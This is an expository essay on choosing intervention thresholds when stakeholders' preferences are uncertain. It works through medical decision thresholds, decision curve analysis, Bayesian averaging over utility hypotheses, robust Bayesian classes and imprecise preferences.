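# Setting intervention thresholds when stakeholder preferences are uncertain

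## The intervention threshold and where preferences enter it

An intervention threshold is the probability of harm above which an overseer should step in. An overseer is any person, committee or program that watches a process and can stop or override it. Examples are a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a tumour that is probably benign, and a program that passes a doubtful tissue sample from an AI classifier to a human pathologist. Overseers act on behalf of stakeholders, the people whose preferences over the outcomes the overseers ought to respect.

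Sensible thresholds vary widely. Clinicians may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives both examples and adds that the approach is not unique to medicine. The thresholds differ because they depend on how bad it would be to act needlessly compared with how bad it would be to miss the disease. That comparison depends on what stakeholders care about, which overseers often know only roughly.

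### Deriving the threshold

The overseer can intervene or leave the process alone, and harm either would or would not follow without intervention. Two of the four combinations are errors: intervening when no harm would have followed (a false positive) and leaving the process alone when harm follows (a false negative).

Here, p is the probability of harm if the overseer does not intervene, C is the loss from a needless intervention, and M is how much worse off stakeholders are when the overseer misses a harm than if it had intervened. M is defined as a difference because intervening rarely removes all the harm. For example, a patient whose cancer is caught in time still goes through the operation and may still die.

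Now compare each option with the better choice in each state of the world. Intervening is the right choice if harm was coming, and wastes C if it was not, which has probability 1 − p. Its average cost is therefore (1 − p)C. Leaving the process alone wastes M with probability p, so its average cost is pM. Intervening is better when

pM > (1 − p)C.

Multiplying out gives pM > C − pC, then p(C + M) > C, and so

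p > C/(C + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. At exactly p = t the options are equally good.

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of M to C, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. In odds, the formula is t/(1 − t) = C/M, which is often easier to think with. A threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses it for prostate biopsies treats a missed high-grade cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*.

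Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975, under the name "therapeutic threshold". They started from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better, so that the best option is the one with the highest probability-weighted average. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original derivation. The benefit B is the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of not treating them. The harm H is the utility of not treating a healthy patient minus the utility of treating them. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula above with B for M and H for C.

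*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill: 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, 5 for a needless operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. So M is 95 − 15 = 80, C is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, about 6%.

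M already accounts for how well the remedy works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, with the two events equally bad. Treatment is then worthwhile for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though nobody's values had changed.

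The formula requires the utilities to stay fixed as p varies. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the event then enters both the probability and the utilities. To avoid this double counting, they treat the underlying condition as certain and put the threshold on the risk of the event.

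### Two preference hypotheses and one forecast

Suppose an overseer has a good forecast, p = 0.3, but is unsure what stakeholders want. Two preference hypotheses remain, each a possible account of the stakeholders' values that fixes the ratio of M to C. Under hypothesis A, a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless intervention. Under hypothesis B, the two are equally bad. Setting C to 1 in both cases gives the following losses.

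| | M/C | Threshold t | Average cost of intervening | Average cost of not intervening | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Intervene |
| Hypothesis B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do not intervene |

The two hypotheses imply different actions, and no calculation with p can resolve the conflict. Together they form the preference set, which is all the hypotheses the overseer has not yet ruled out, with no probabilities attached. Their thresholds bound a threshold band from 0.1 to 0.5. Under both hypotheses, the overseer should leave the process alone if p is below 0.1 and intervene if it is above 0.5. The hypotheses conflict only within the band, and 0.3 is well inside it.

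A band this wide is realistic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions about ADNEX with clinicians from different countries produced reasonable thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts up to 19 needless operations for each cancer treated at the 5% threshold, and up to three for every two cancers treated at 40%.

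The obvious response is to elicit people's preferences through questions, choices in made-up cases or observed behaviour. Different methods can give very different answers. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of tuberculosis treatment, found that most physicians said they would treat only above a threshold somewhere between a 20% and 50% probability of tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of its treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3%.

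Part of the gap may arise because clinicians in the reviewed studies seemed to count a death from unjustified treatment as worse than a death from justified treatment. That could be a real preference that the calculation left out, or a reaction they would give up on reflection. The numbers are compatible with either, so an overseer who has asked people for their threshold may still have a wide range of possible values.

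### What a better forecast can settle

The overseer in the example is unsure of two things. Whether harm will follow is a question about the world, and p expresses the answer. How bad a missed harm is next to a needless intervention is a question about preferences, and it determines t. (Facts enter t as well, such as how often an operation goes wrong. The example holds those fixed, so that all the remaining uncertainty about t is uncertainty about preferences.)

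Better forecasting improves only the estimate of p. Wynants and colleagues note that if a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the threshold depends only on the costs or utilities. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* that a dataset recording each person's predicted risk and whether the disease was present contains no information about the costs or benefits of intervention. Adding more records of the same kind would therefore not help set the threshold.

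People who derive thresholds from such data have to assume the preferences. A common method is to pick the threshold that produces the fewest total errors, which treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, as hypothesis B does. For the ADNEX data, this gives a threshold of 31%, compared with 6% from the relative harms above. According to Wynants and colleagues' figures, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% increases the share of cancers missed from 2% to 12%, and reduces the share of women with benign tumours who have a needless intervention from 39% to 15%. Someone might defend that trade, but they would have to compare the harm of missed cancers with the harm of needless surgery.

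Better information can still make the disagreement irrelevant to a particular case. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) accounts for the value of further testing by splitting the single threshold in two. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment. A test is worth doing only between the two thresholds.

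De Rooij and colleagues give the formulas. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of harmful cases that the test flags, and Sp (specificity) the share of harmless cases that it clears. If the test itself is free and safe, then

testing threshold = (1 − Sp)C / [(1 − Sp)C + Se·M]

test-treatment threshold = Sp·C / [Sp·C + (1 − Se)M].

A test with a real cost or risk is worth doing over a narrower range.

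In the running example, a free test flags 80% of harmful cases and clears 90% of harmless ones. Under A the zone runs from about 1% to 33%, and under B from 11% to 82%. The forecast of 30% lies in both zones, so the overseer should test under either hypothesis. If the test flags the case, the probability of harm rises to 77%, above both thresholds, so the overseer should intervene. If the test clears it, the probability falls to just under 9%, below both, so the overseer should not intervene.

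The thresholds are still 0.1 and 0.5, and only p has changed. A weaker test that flags 60% of harmful cases and clears 70% of harmless ones would move p to 0.46 if it flagged the case and 0.20 if it cleared it. Both values lie between the thresholds, so the hypotheses would still imply different decisions. In the running example, the overseer has no further test to run and must act on p = 0.3.

All of this assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Out of 100 cases rated at 30%, for example, about 30 end in harm if nobody intervenes. Without calibration, even a well-chosen threshold leads to wrong decisions. Kerr and colleagues describe a model that reports double everyone's true risk, paired with a threshold of 6%. People whom the model rates between 6% and 12% get the intervention, though their true risk is below 6% and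 they would be better off without it. Real models can also be miscalibrated. In the validation study that Van Calster and colleagues use, doctors found 23% more cancers than ADNEX had predicted.

"Calibrated" has another meaning in work on overseeing AI agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses it for adjusting an oversight system's caution until bad outcomes stay below a chosen rate. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. An overseer whose forecasts match frequencies perfectly may still not know where to put the threshold, and a tuning procedure can hit its target rate with scores that are not probabilities.

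### Decision curve analysis

Medical statisticians have long dealt with disagreement about thresholds, because the people who build a prediction model seldom know the preferences of everyone who will use it. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to evaluate models despite this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They assume that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment is informative about how that patient weighs unnecessary treatment against missed treatment. Each threshold then represents a set of preferences, and an analyst can score a model separately under each one.

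The score is called net benefit:

net benefit = true-positive rate − false-positive rate × t/(1 − t).

Both rates here are shares of all cases, although in other contexts "true-positive rate" means the share of harmful cases caught. The factor t/(1 − t), which equals C/M, is the weight of one needless intervention relative to one harm caught. At t = 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine needless interventions cancel out the benefit of catching one harm.

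In Van Calster and colleagues' data, 434 of 894 women with an ovarian tumour had a malignant one. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44, which is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless surgery. Operating on all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.43, and operating on none has a net benefit of zero by definition. At this threshold, the model is therefore better than both policies, but only slightly better than operating on everyone.

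A decision curve plots net benefit against t. Vickers and colleagues suggest reading the horizontal axis as "preference". The doctor of a younger man with school-age children who badly wants any lethal cancer found early would be towards the left. The doctor of an older patient, sceptical about early detection and reluctant to biopsy, would be further right. If one model has the highest curve over the whole range of reasonable thresholds, everyone whose threshold falls in that range can adopt it without first agreeing on values. ADNEX meets this condition between 5% and 40%.

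The method is now standard for medical AI. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists net benefit with a decision curve among the measures that developers should always report. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a decision curve for an AI system that reads breast cell samples, where the intervention is escalation to an expert or a confirmatory tissue test. It interprets the curve at thresholds from 0.05, where a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as a needless escalation, to 0.30, where it counts about 2.3 times as much.

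Kerr and colleagues warn against picking the threshold where the decision curve is highest. Decision curves usually slope downwards, so this would nearly always favour a low threshold, whatever anyone's preferences were. The right way to read the plot is to choose a threshold for other reasons, then compare the policies at that threshold. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, add that net benefits at different thresholds are not comparable without further assumptions. The formula fixes the value of a true positive at 1 for every t, but this unit may not be worth the same to people with different preferences.

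Each point on the curve also assumes that everyone in the population weighs false positives against false negatives in the same way. Kerr and colleagues construct a population of two groups in which a model scores 0.196 overall at a threshold of 0.4, but only 0.143 in the group whose threshold is 0.4. Groups with different preferences therefore need separate curves.

The curve tells the overseer with a forecast of 0.3 little that is new. In a large batch of cases that all carry this risk, intervening in every one has a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.7 × t/(1 − t), which is 0.22 at hypothesis A's threshold and −0.40 at hypothesis B's. Never intervening has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. The two lines cross at t = 0.3, inside the band, so neither policy is best across the whole band. To act without learning more about the stakeholders, the overseer needs a rule for handling A and B together,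 such as averaging over them, leaving the preferences imprecise or minimising the largest regret.

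## Averaging over possible preferences and testing the result

A Bayesian overseer would handle hypotheses A and B by putting a probability on each and choosing the option with the lower average expected loss. Bayesians already do this with facts. A doctor who cannot tell whether a tumour is malignant works with the probability that it is, and on the Bayesian view the patient's values are one more thing that the doctor does not know but has some evidence about. (The probability of a preference hypothesis is its "weight", a separate word to keep it apart from p, the probability of harm.)

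### Preferences as one more unknown

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this idea to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends heavily on how she weighs a miscarriage against having a child with Down's syndrome. A doctor cannot fully learn her preferences, because the decision model has 108 possible outcomes, the questions are hard, and a significant share of people answer them inconsistently even with training. Clinicians had often used one "universal" set of values for all patients, which led them to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

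Chajewska and colleagues instead treated each woman's utility function as a random draw from a population of similar women. They estimated the population's distribution from the utility functions of 51 women considering prenatal diagnosis, recorded in an earlier study, so the weights are based on data. A new patient starts with the population's distribution, and each answer she gives narrows it.

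The calculation is easier than it sounds. For a person with utility function u, the expected utility of an option d is

EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) × u(s),

summed over the possible outcomes s. This is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over many utility functions gives the same number as putting the average utility of each outcome into the formula once. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, used the same rule for software that makes decisions on a user's behalf. (A POMDP is a model of decisions taken in steps while part of the situation stays hidden, in this case the user's utility function.) Boutilier (2003) called the rule "expected expected utility", because it takes one expectation over what will happen and another over what the person wants.

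For an intervention threshold, this means averaging C and M over the hypotheses and using the averages in the usual formula:

t = (average C) / (average C + average M).

A and B specify only the ratio of M to C, so the overseer first has to choose a utility scale, a convention for putting different hypotheses in a common unit. One convention makes C and M add up to 1 under every hypothesis. With equal weights, the example looks like this.

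| | Weight | C | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

On this scale t is equal to C, so the averaged threshold is just the weighted average of the two thresholds. (The scale matters, as Boutilier warned: with C set to 1 under both hypotheses, equal weights would give a threshold of 0.17.)

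The forecast is also 0.30. Intervening and leaving the process alone both have an average loss of 0.21, so the rule allows either. Each option is worse by 0.20 under one of the hypotheses, so whichever the overseer picks will fall short of what the stakeholders would have chosen by 0.10 on average. Chajewska and colleagues call this average shortfall the "expected utility loss".

The averaged threshold treats a missed harm as 2.3 times as bad as a needless intervention, a ratio that neither A nor B supports. Someone might object to the threshold for that reason, but the forecast also matches neither of the possibilities it summarizes. Harm will either follow or not, and p = 0.3 describes neither outcome. Anyone who accepts acting on p as a summary of two possible futures needs some further reason to reject a summary of two possible sets of values.

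### Averaging p and preferences together

In the example so far, p is the same whichever hypothesis is true. If p differs between hypotheses, averaging the forecasts and the preferences separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose C is 1 and there are two equally likely cases. In the first, p = 0.4 and M = 1. In the second, p = 0.1 and M = 9.

| | p | M | Cost of not intervening, pM | Cost of intervening, 1 − p |
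|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second case | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two cases | 0.25 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Suppose a forecasting team reports only its average p, 0.25, and an ethics panel reports only its average M, 5. The overseer would calculate a missed-harm cost of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and intervene, because this exceeds the intervention cost of 0.75. But the correct average missed-harm cost is 0.65, which is below the intervention cost, so the overseer should leave the process alone. Intervening is worse in the first case and no better in the second.

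The error comes from the correlation between p and M. Harm is more likely in the case where it matters less, and multiplying the two averages doesn't account for this. The covariance of p and M is −0.60, which is the difference between 0.65 and 1.25. If p and M were independent, the two calculations would agree.

Risk and preferences could be correlated in practice, since the risk of a chromosomal abnormality rises with the mother's age and women of different ages may well feel differently about the outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues had too few women in their data to check, so they assumed that preferences do not change with age. If a doctor is treating a single patient and knows her age, the only danger is that the doctor starts from the wrong distribution of preferences. A clinic that wanted one policy for women of all ages would have to average over risk and preferences jointly.

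There is a deeper reason why the two belong together. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, recall a point that the statistician Herman Rubin made in 1987: Bayesian decision theory uses probabilities and losses only through their product. For the overseer, the rule is to intervene when

p/(1 − p) × M/C > 1.

Doubling the odds of harm has the same effect as doubling M/C. Someone who saw only a cautious overseer's decisions could not tell whether the overseer thinks harm is likely or thinks it is terrible. Robert and Rousseau conclude that a test of how fragile a decision is should cover the losses as well as the probabilities. In *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, Abraham and Cadre (2004) show that a change of prior (the probabilities held before seeing the data) can be rewritten as a change of loss function, so results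 about uncertain losses also apply to many problems about uncertain priors.

### From one set of weights to a class

Fifty-one utility functions are not many, and most overseers have no such database. Equal weights on A and B might mean that the overseer has good evidence for an even split, or only that the overseer had to choose some weights. *Issues in Robustness Analysis* (Goldstein, 2016) describes the general problem as a mismatch between what Bayesian analysis formally requires and the assessments people actually make.

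Leading Bayesians had long admitted this. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, quote Bruno de Finetti saying that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable", so one should examine what happens when it varies within a reasonable neighbourhood. They also cite James Berger's point that nobody can elicit a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. Robust Bayesian analysis grew out of these worries and was very active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. It replaces the single prior and single loss function with a class of each, then checks how much the answer changes.

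*Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions* (Arias, Hernández and colleagues, 2003) defines one option as dominating another if its expected loss is no higher for any combination of prior and loss function in the two classes, and is lower for at least one. The analyst discards the dominated options and reports the rest, called non-dominated, usually with the range of each one's expected loss.

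Suppose the overseer is unwilling to say that A has a weight of exactly 0.5, but is comfortable saying that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. On the scale where C + M = 1, a weight of w on A gives

t = 0.1w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 − 0.4w,

which runs from 0.22 to 0.38. At p = 0.3 the expected losses are as follows.

| Weight on A | Threshold | Intervening | Not intervening | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
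| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.266 | 0.186 | Do not intervene, by 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.210 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.154 | 0.234 | Intervene, by 0.08 |

Neither option dominates the other at this forecast, so the analysis rules out neither. It still settles more cases than the two hypotheses alone could, because the better option now depends on the weights only for forecasts between 0.22 and 0.38. At p = 0.45, intervening is better under every set of weights in the class.

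The table also shows the expected regret from getting the weights wrong, which is an option's average loss minus the best option's average loss under the same weights. For both options, it is at most 0.08. This is less than half of the 0.20 at stake between A and B, but not trivial compared with average losses of around 0.2.

When the class contains different loss functions, the decision is uncertain only if the ranking of the options changes, even if the expected losses vary widely. Suppose the overseer is sure of hypothesis A but unsure of the unit, so that C and M could be 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.2 and 1.8. The expected loss of intervening at p = 0.3 then ranges from 0.07 to 0.14, but intervening is the better option throughout that range.

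### How analysts build a class

The most widely used class starts from one elicited prior and assumes that part of it may be wrong. Arias-Nicolás, Ruggeri and Suárez-Llorens (2016), in *New Classes of Priors Based on Stochastic Orders and Distortion Functions*, write this "contamination" class as

(1 − ε) × elicited prior + ε × q,

where q can be any distribution from a list that the analyst allows. The number ε expresses how much of the elicited prior the analyst distrusts.

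The range from 0.3 to 0.7 for the weight on A is a class of this kind. If the starting weights are equal, ε is 0.4, and q can divide its weight between A and B in any way, the weight on A is 0.6 × 0.5 plus anything from 0 to 0.4. If q could also put weight on hypotheses the overseer has already ruled out, however extreme, the threshold would run from 0.18 to 0.58 instead of 0.22 to 0.38. Analysts usually restrict q to prevent this widening.

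Abraham and Cadre instead put the uncertainty directly into the loss function. They take two extreme loss functions and admit every loss function whose slope, the rate at which the loss changes as the decision changes, lies between theirs. This class is infinite, but the largest regret always occurs at one of the two extremes, so the analyst only has to calculate regret for those two. Similarly, if the overseer's ratio of M to C could be anything between 1 and 9, the largest regret on the fixed scale still occurs under A or B.

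Quantile losses apply when the decision is an amount rather than a yes or no. Suppose the overseer must choose the height of a barrier against an unknown water level, where each unit too high costs C and each unit too low costs M. The best height is then the M/(C + M) quantile of the overseer's probability distribution for the water level. This cost ratio is the parameter of the loss function and equals 1 − t. Under hypothesis A the best height is the 90th percentile, and under hypothesis B it is the median. Arias and colleagues prove that, if the overseer's distribution is precise and its quantiles are unique, the non-dominated options are exactly the heights between these two quantiles.

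More data can shrink the set of non-dominated options, depending on what the data are about. In one of Arias and colleagues' examples, a statistician estimates a fixed quantity from a sample, using a class of quantile losses. The non-dominated set is 0.094 wide after 10 observations and 0.001 wide after 1,000. It shrinks because every loss function in the class has the same best estimate once the quantity is known.

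In Abraham and Cadre's dam example, building costs 10 per metre of height, and a flood costs 100 for every metre by which the water tops the dam. They treat this loss function as a convenient approximation and consider a class of alternatives around it. After 100 simulated observations of peak water levels, the convenient loss function gives a best height of 4.5 metres, but the best height ranges from 2.7 to 7.7 metres across the class. Building to 4.5 metres could cost up to 19.5 more than the best choice, roughly the price of two extra metres of dam. Further observations would hardly help. Even if we knew the distribution of floods exactly, we would not know the height of the next one, and the best heights across the class would still span about 5 metres. Likewise, A and B would still conflict if the overseer knew the 30% exactly.

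### Neighbourhoods around a model

Watson and Holmes revived the subject for models that their users know to be wrong. Large datasets often force statisticians to use approximations, and the question is whether a decision based on one would survive if the model were somewhat different. They start from a reference model, the best one available, and consider every distribution within a certain distance of it. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a distribution π and a reference distribution π₀ is

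KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π × log(π/π₀).

The divergence between a distribution and the reference model is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. All distributions with a divergence of at most r form a ball of radius r around the reference model.

For each option they then find the distribution in the ball that makes the option look worst. To get it, they multiply the reference probability of each state by exp(λ × loss in that state), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This moves probability from states where the option does well to states where it does badly. λ is zero when the ball's radius is zero and increases with the radius.

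Watson and Holmes assume that the loss function is known, and they say that their framework ignores errors in it. But we can extend their method to the overseer's problem by treating a preference hypothesis as an unknown state. With equal weights on A and B as the reference, a 70–30 split has a divergence of 0.7 × log(1.4) + 0.3 × log(0.6), or about 0.082. A ball of that radius therefore contains the weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the same class as before. (The closeness of 0.082 to the regret of 0.08 is a coincidence.) The worst distribution for intervening puts 70% on B, and the worst for not intervening puts 70% on A.

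Robert and Rousseau find it puzzling that each action gets its own distribution, chosen after the action. They accept this for evaluating one action, but not for picking a new one. The example supports them. The worst-case expected loss is 0.266 for intervening and 0.234 for not intervening, but the first figure assumes that B is the more likely hypothesis and the second assumes that A is. No overseer can believe both, so the lower figure doesn't show that not intervening is better. Watson and Holmes partly avoid the problem with a second test, which finds the worst distribution for the difference in loss between two options.

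They also offer a method that draws random distributions centred on the reference model and records how often each option is best, rather than focusing on the worst case. A parameter, α, controls how tightly the draws cluster. With A and B equally weighted and α set to 2, the weight on A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a forecast of 0.35, intervening is best whenever that weight is above 0.375, which happens in 62.5% of draws. At a forecast of 0.3, intervening is best in 50% of draws, however tightly they cluster.

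The two methods can disagree. In a made-up decision about whether to fund a vaccine publicly, Watson and Holmes found that the status quo had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its loss varied more. A very small radius was enough to make vaccination the better choice under the worst-case method, but under random perturbations vaccination never became the option more likely to be better. The worst-case method gives more weight to an option's bad outcomes, so it penalises options with a long tail of them.

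Watson and Holmes's main application was breast cancer screening, with 32 schedules that differed in starting age and frequency. The best schedule began at 59 and repeated every 15 months. Small changes to the model were enough to make a different schedule the best, but the top schedules had nearly the same expected loss. Watson and Holmes call the problem "loss robust", because the expected loss hardly changes, but not "decision robust", because the best option does. An overseer can often accept this, since choosing among almost equally good options makes little difference.

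The loss function in that application treated a tumour missed by screening as 1,000 times as bad as one screen. Watson and Holmes took the figure from earlier work, did not try to justify it, and noted that the best schedule depends heavily on it. They tested only the medical model and kept the ratio that corresponds to M/C fixed, so a stakeholder who doubted the 1,000 would learn little from the result.

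### Whether the class is as arbitrary as the weights

One objection is that the class, which lets the weight on A range from 0.3 to 0.7, is no less arbitrary than the single set of weights it replaces. If the overseer had said 0.4 to 0.6, the threshold would range only from 0.26 to 0.34 and the largest expected regret would be 0.04. An analyst can therefore make a decision look more or less robust by choosing a smaller or larger class.

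Robert and Rousseau make this point against Watson and Holmes, writing that Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods are "rather abstract objects", so nobody can set the radius by intuition. This seems right. A committee could sensibly argue about whether A deserves a weight of 0.7, but hardly about whether the radius should be 0.082. Watson and Holmes agree that choosing the radius remains an open problem. Among other things, they suggest capping it at the point where the worst-case distribution puts 99% of its probability on 1% of the simulated outcomes, which is a very generous limit. They also mention a proposal from economics to base the radius on how easily one could distinguish the rival models using the available data.

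A fixed radius can also give a false impression of robustness. Suppose the overseer surveys stakeholders to estimate what share of them hold A. With a bell-shaped distribution, a ball of radius r lets the mean move by √(2r) standard deviations, which is about 0.4 when r is 0.082. If 100 people split evenly, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the estimate can move by 2 points. With 10,000 people, also evenly split, it can move by only 0.2 points. The result looks ten times more robust, even if every respondent misunderstood the question in the same way. Robert and Rousseau argue more generally that a large dataset shrinks the neighbourhood whether or not the model is good.

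Defenders of robust analysis can reply that it is a check on a decision, not a new rule for making one. According to Arias-Nicolás, Ruggeri and Suárez-Llorens, if the range of answers is small, the analyst can use the original prior, knowing that reasonable changes to it make little difference. If the range is large, the analyst should elicit more information, collect more data or analyse the problem further. A class of priors used for this purpose does not have to be exactly right. The researchers list requirements that Berger proposed, including that a class should be easy to elicit and interpret, and that it should contain every reasonable prior and no unreasonable ones. People can argue about whether a class meets these requirements without agreeing on a single set of weights.

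The reply is more convincing if the analyst reports how large the class must be to change the decision. Watson and Holmes do something like this when they plot expected losses against the radius and look for the point where two options cross. At a forecast of 0.45, an overseer who starts from equal weights would intervene, and would change course only if the weight on A fell below one in eight. Readers can then judge whether a weight that low is plausible. At a forecast of 0.3, the decision changes at equal weights, so even the slightest doubt about the weights is enough to change it.

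In that second case the check has worked, but the overseer still has to act. The non-dominated set is often too large to serve as a decision, as Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues (2009) point out in *Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions*. Some theorists would stop there and say that the overseer is undecided. Others add a criterion for choosing within the set, such as the smallest worst-case expected loss or the smallest worst-case regret. Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues prefer a third, the smallest worst-case percentage increase over the best achievable loss. In their example with three possible distributions, the expected-loss criterion leads to a loss of 1.1 where 0.1 was achievable, an increase of 1,000%. The largest increase is 250% under the regret criterion and about 8% under their own.

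At p = 0.3, with the weight on A between 0.3 and 0.7, the three criteria produce different results. The worst-case rule favours leaving the process alone, with a loss of 0.234 against 0.266 for intervening. The regret rule ranks the two options equally, at 0.08 each. The percentage rule favours intervening, because the loss from intervening is at most 43% higher than that of the best option, while the loss from not intervening can be 52% higher.

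## Letting preferences stay imprecise

Putting weights on hypotheses A and B makes sense if one of them is true of the stakeholders and the overseer doesn't yet know which. But the stakeholders may not have an exact preference to discover. If asked whether a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, three times as bad, or no worse, they could truthfully answer that they have never decided. Either a single ratio or precise weights over several ratios would then misdescribe them. On this view, the overseer should keep the preference set as it is and work out what follows from it.

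A small change to the options can help distinguish being undecided from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of choosing between a career in the military and one as a priest. If someone found the two exactly equal, a slightly higher military salary would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The overseer can use the same test on stakeholders who cannot choose at a forecast of 0.3. If their threshold is exactly 0.3, they should oppose intervention at 0.29. If they still cannot choose at 0.25 and at 0.35, they have no exact threshold, or none that they know of.

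Philosophers disagree about that last qualification. Epistemicists think that either one option is always better or the two are equal, and that we sometimes cannot tell which. Others think that "better" is vague, or that nobody can compare such options at all. Ruth Chang thinks that people can compare them and find them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Epistemicists can go back to averaging, because they treat the ratio of M to C as one more unknown fact. On the other views, there is no true ratio for the overseer to put weights on. But a stakeholder who has a ratio without knowing it may answer every question the same way as one who has none.

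### Indecision about beliefs and about tastes

Expected utility theory rests on several axioms. One of them, completeness, requires a person to rank any two options or call them equal. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that without this axiom there is still a utility function that agrees with every preference the person does have, although it also ranks pairs that the person does not. Usually many functions fit, and later theorists used the whole set. In their models, a person prefers option d to option e exactly when

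EU(d, u) > EU(e, u) for every u in the set.

Stakeholders whose set contains A and B prefer intervention when p is above both thresholds and have no preference when p lies between them.

The same idea works for beliefs. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, follow the economist Truman Bewley and give each trader one utility function and a set of probability distributions. A trader prefers one bundle of goods to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella distinguished this "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes", where the probabilities are exact and the utilities are not. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane allowed for both at once. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty with indecisiveness in tastes*, reports that Galaabaatar and Karni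 did too, and that they also gave axioms for the case of one probability distribution and many utility functions. The running example has indecisiveness only in tastes, with p fixed at 0.3 and M/C anywhere from 1 to 9.

A single failure to choose doesn't show whether someone is undecided about tastes or about probabilities. Someone who is sure that a missed harm is three times as bad, but thinks its probability could be anything from 12.5% to 56%, is exactly as undecided as the stakeholders in the example. To tell the two apart, the overseer could ask about a made-up case with a known risk, such as a lottery, where only indecision about tastes would remain.

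Most of the experimental work concerns beliefs. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 people who repeatedly divided money between three assets. One asset had a known one-in-three chance of paying out, and the chances of the other two were unknown. The researchers calculated how much each person's budgets would have to shrink for the choices to fit a theory. A cut of less than a tenth was enough to fit ordinary expected utility for 28.6% of people, and enough to meet the looser conditions required by models with several probability distributions for 68.2%. Looser conditions are bound to fit more people, and participants had no way to say that they were undecided, so the result is modest support for sets of beliefs and little evidence about tastes.

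Requiring unanimity across a set of utilities also raises a theoretical worry. Suppose one policy certainly leads to five needless interventions and one missed harm. A second policy leads, with equal probability, to seven needless interventions or two missed harms. With C set to 1, the first policy has a loss of 14 under A and 6 under B, while the second has an expected loss of 12.5 under A and 4.5 under B. The stakeholders therefore prefer the second policy. Yet they do not prefer either of its possible outcomes to the first policy, because seven needless interventions are worse under B and two missed harms are worse under A.

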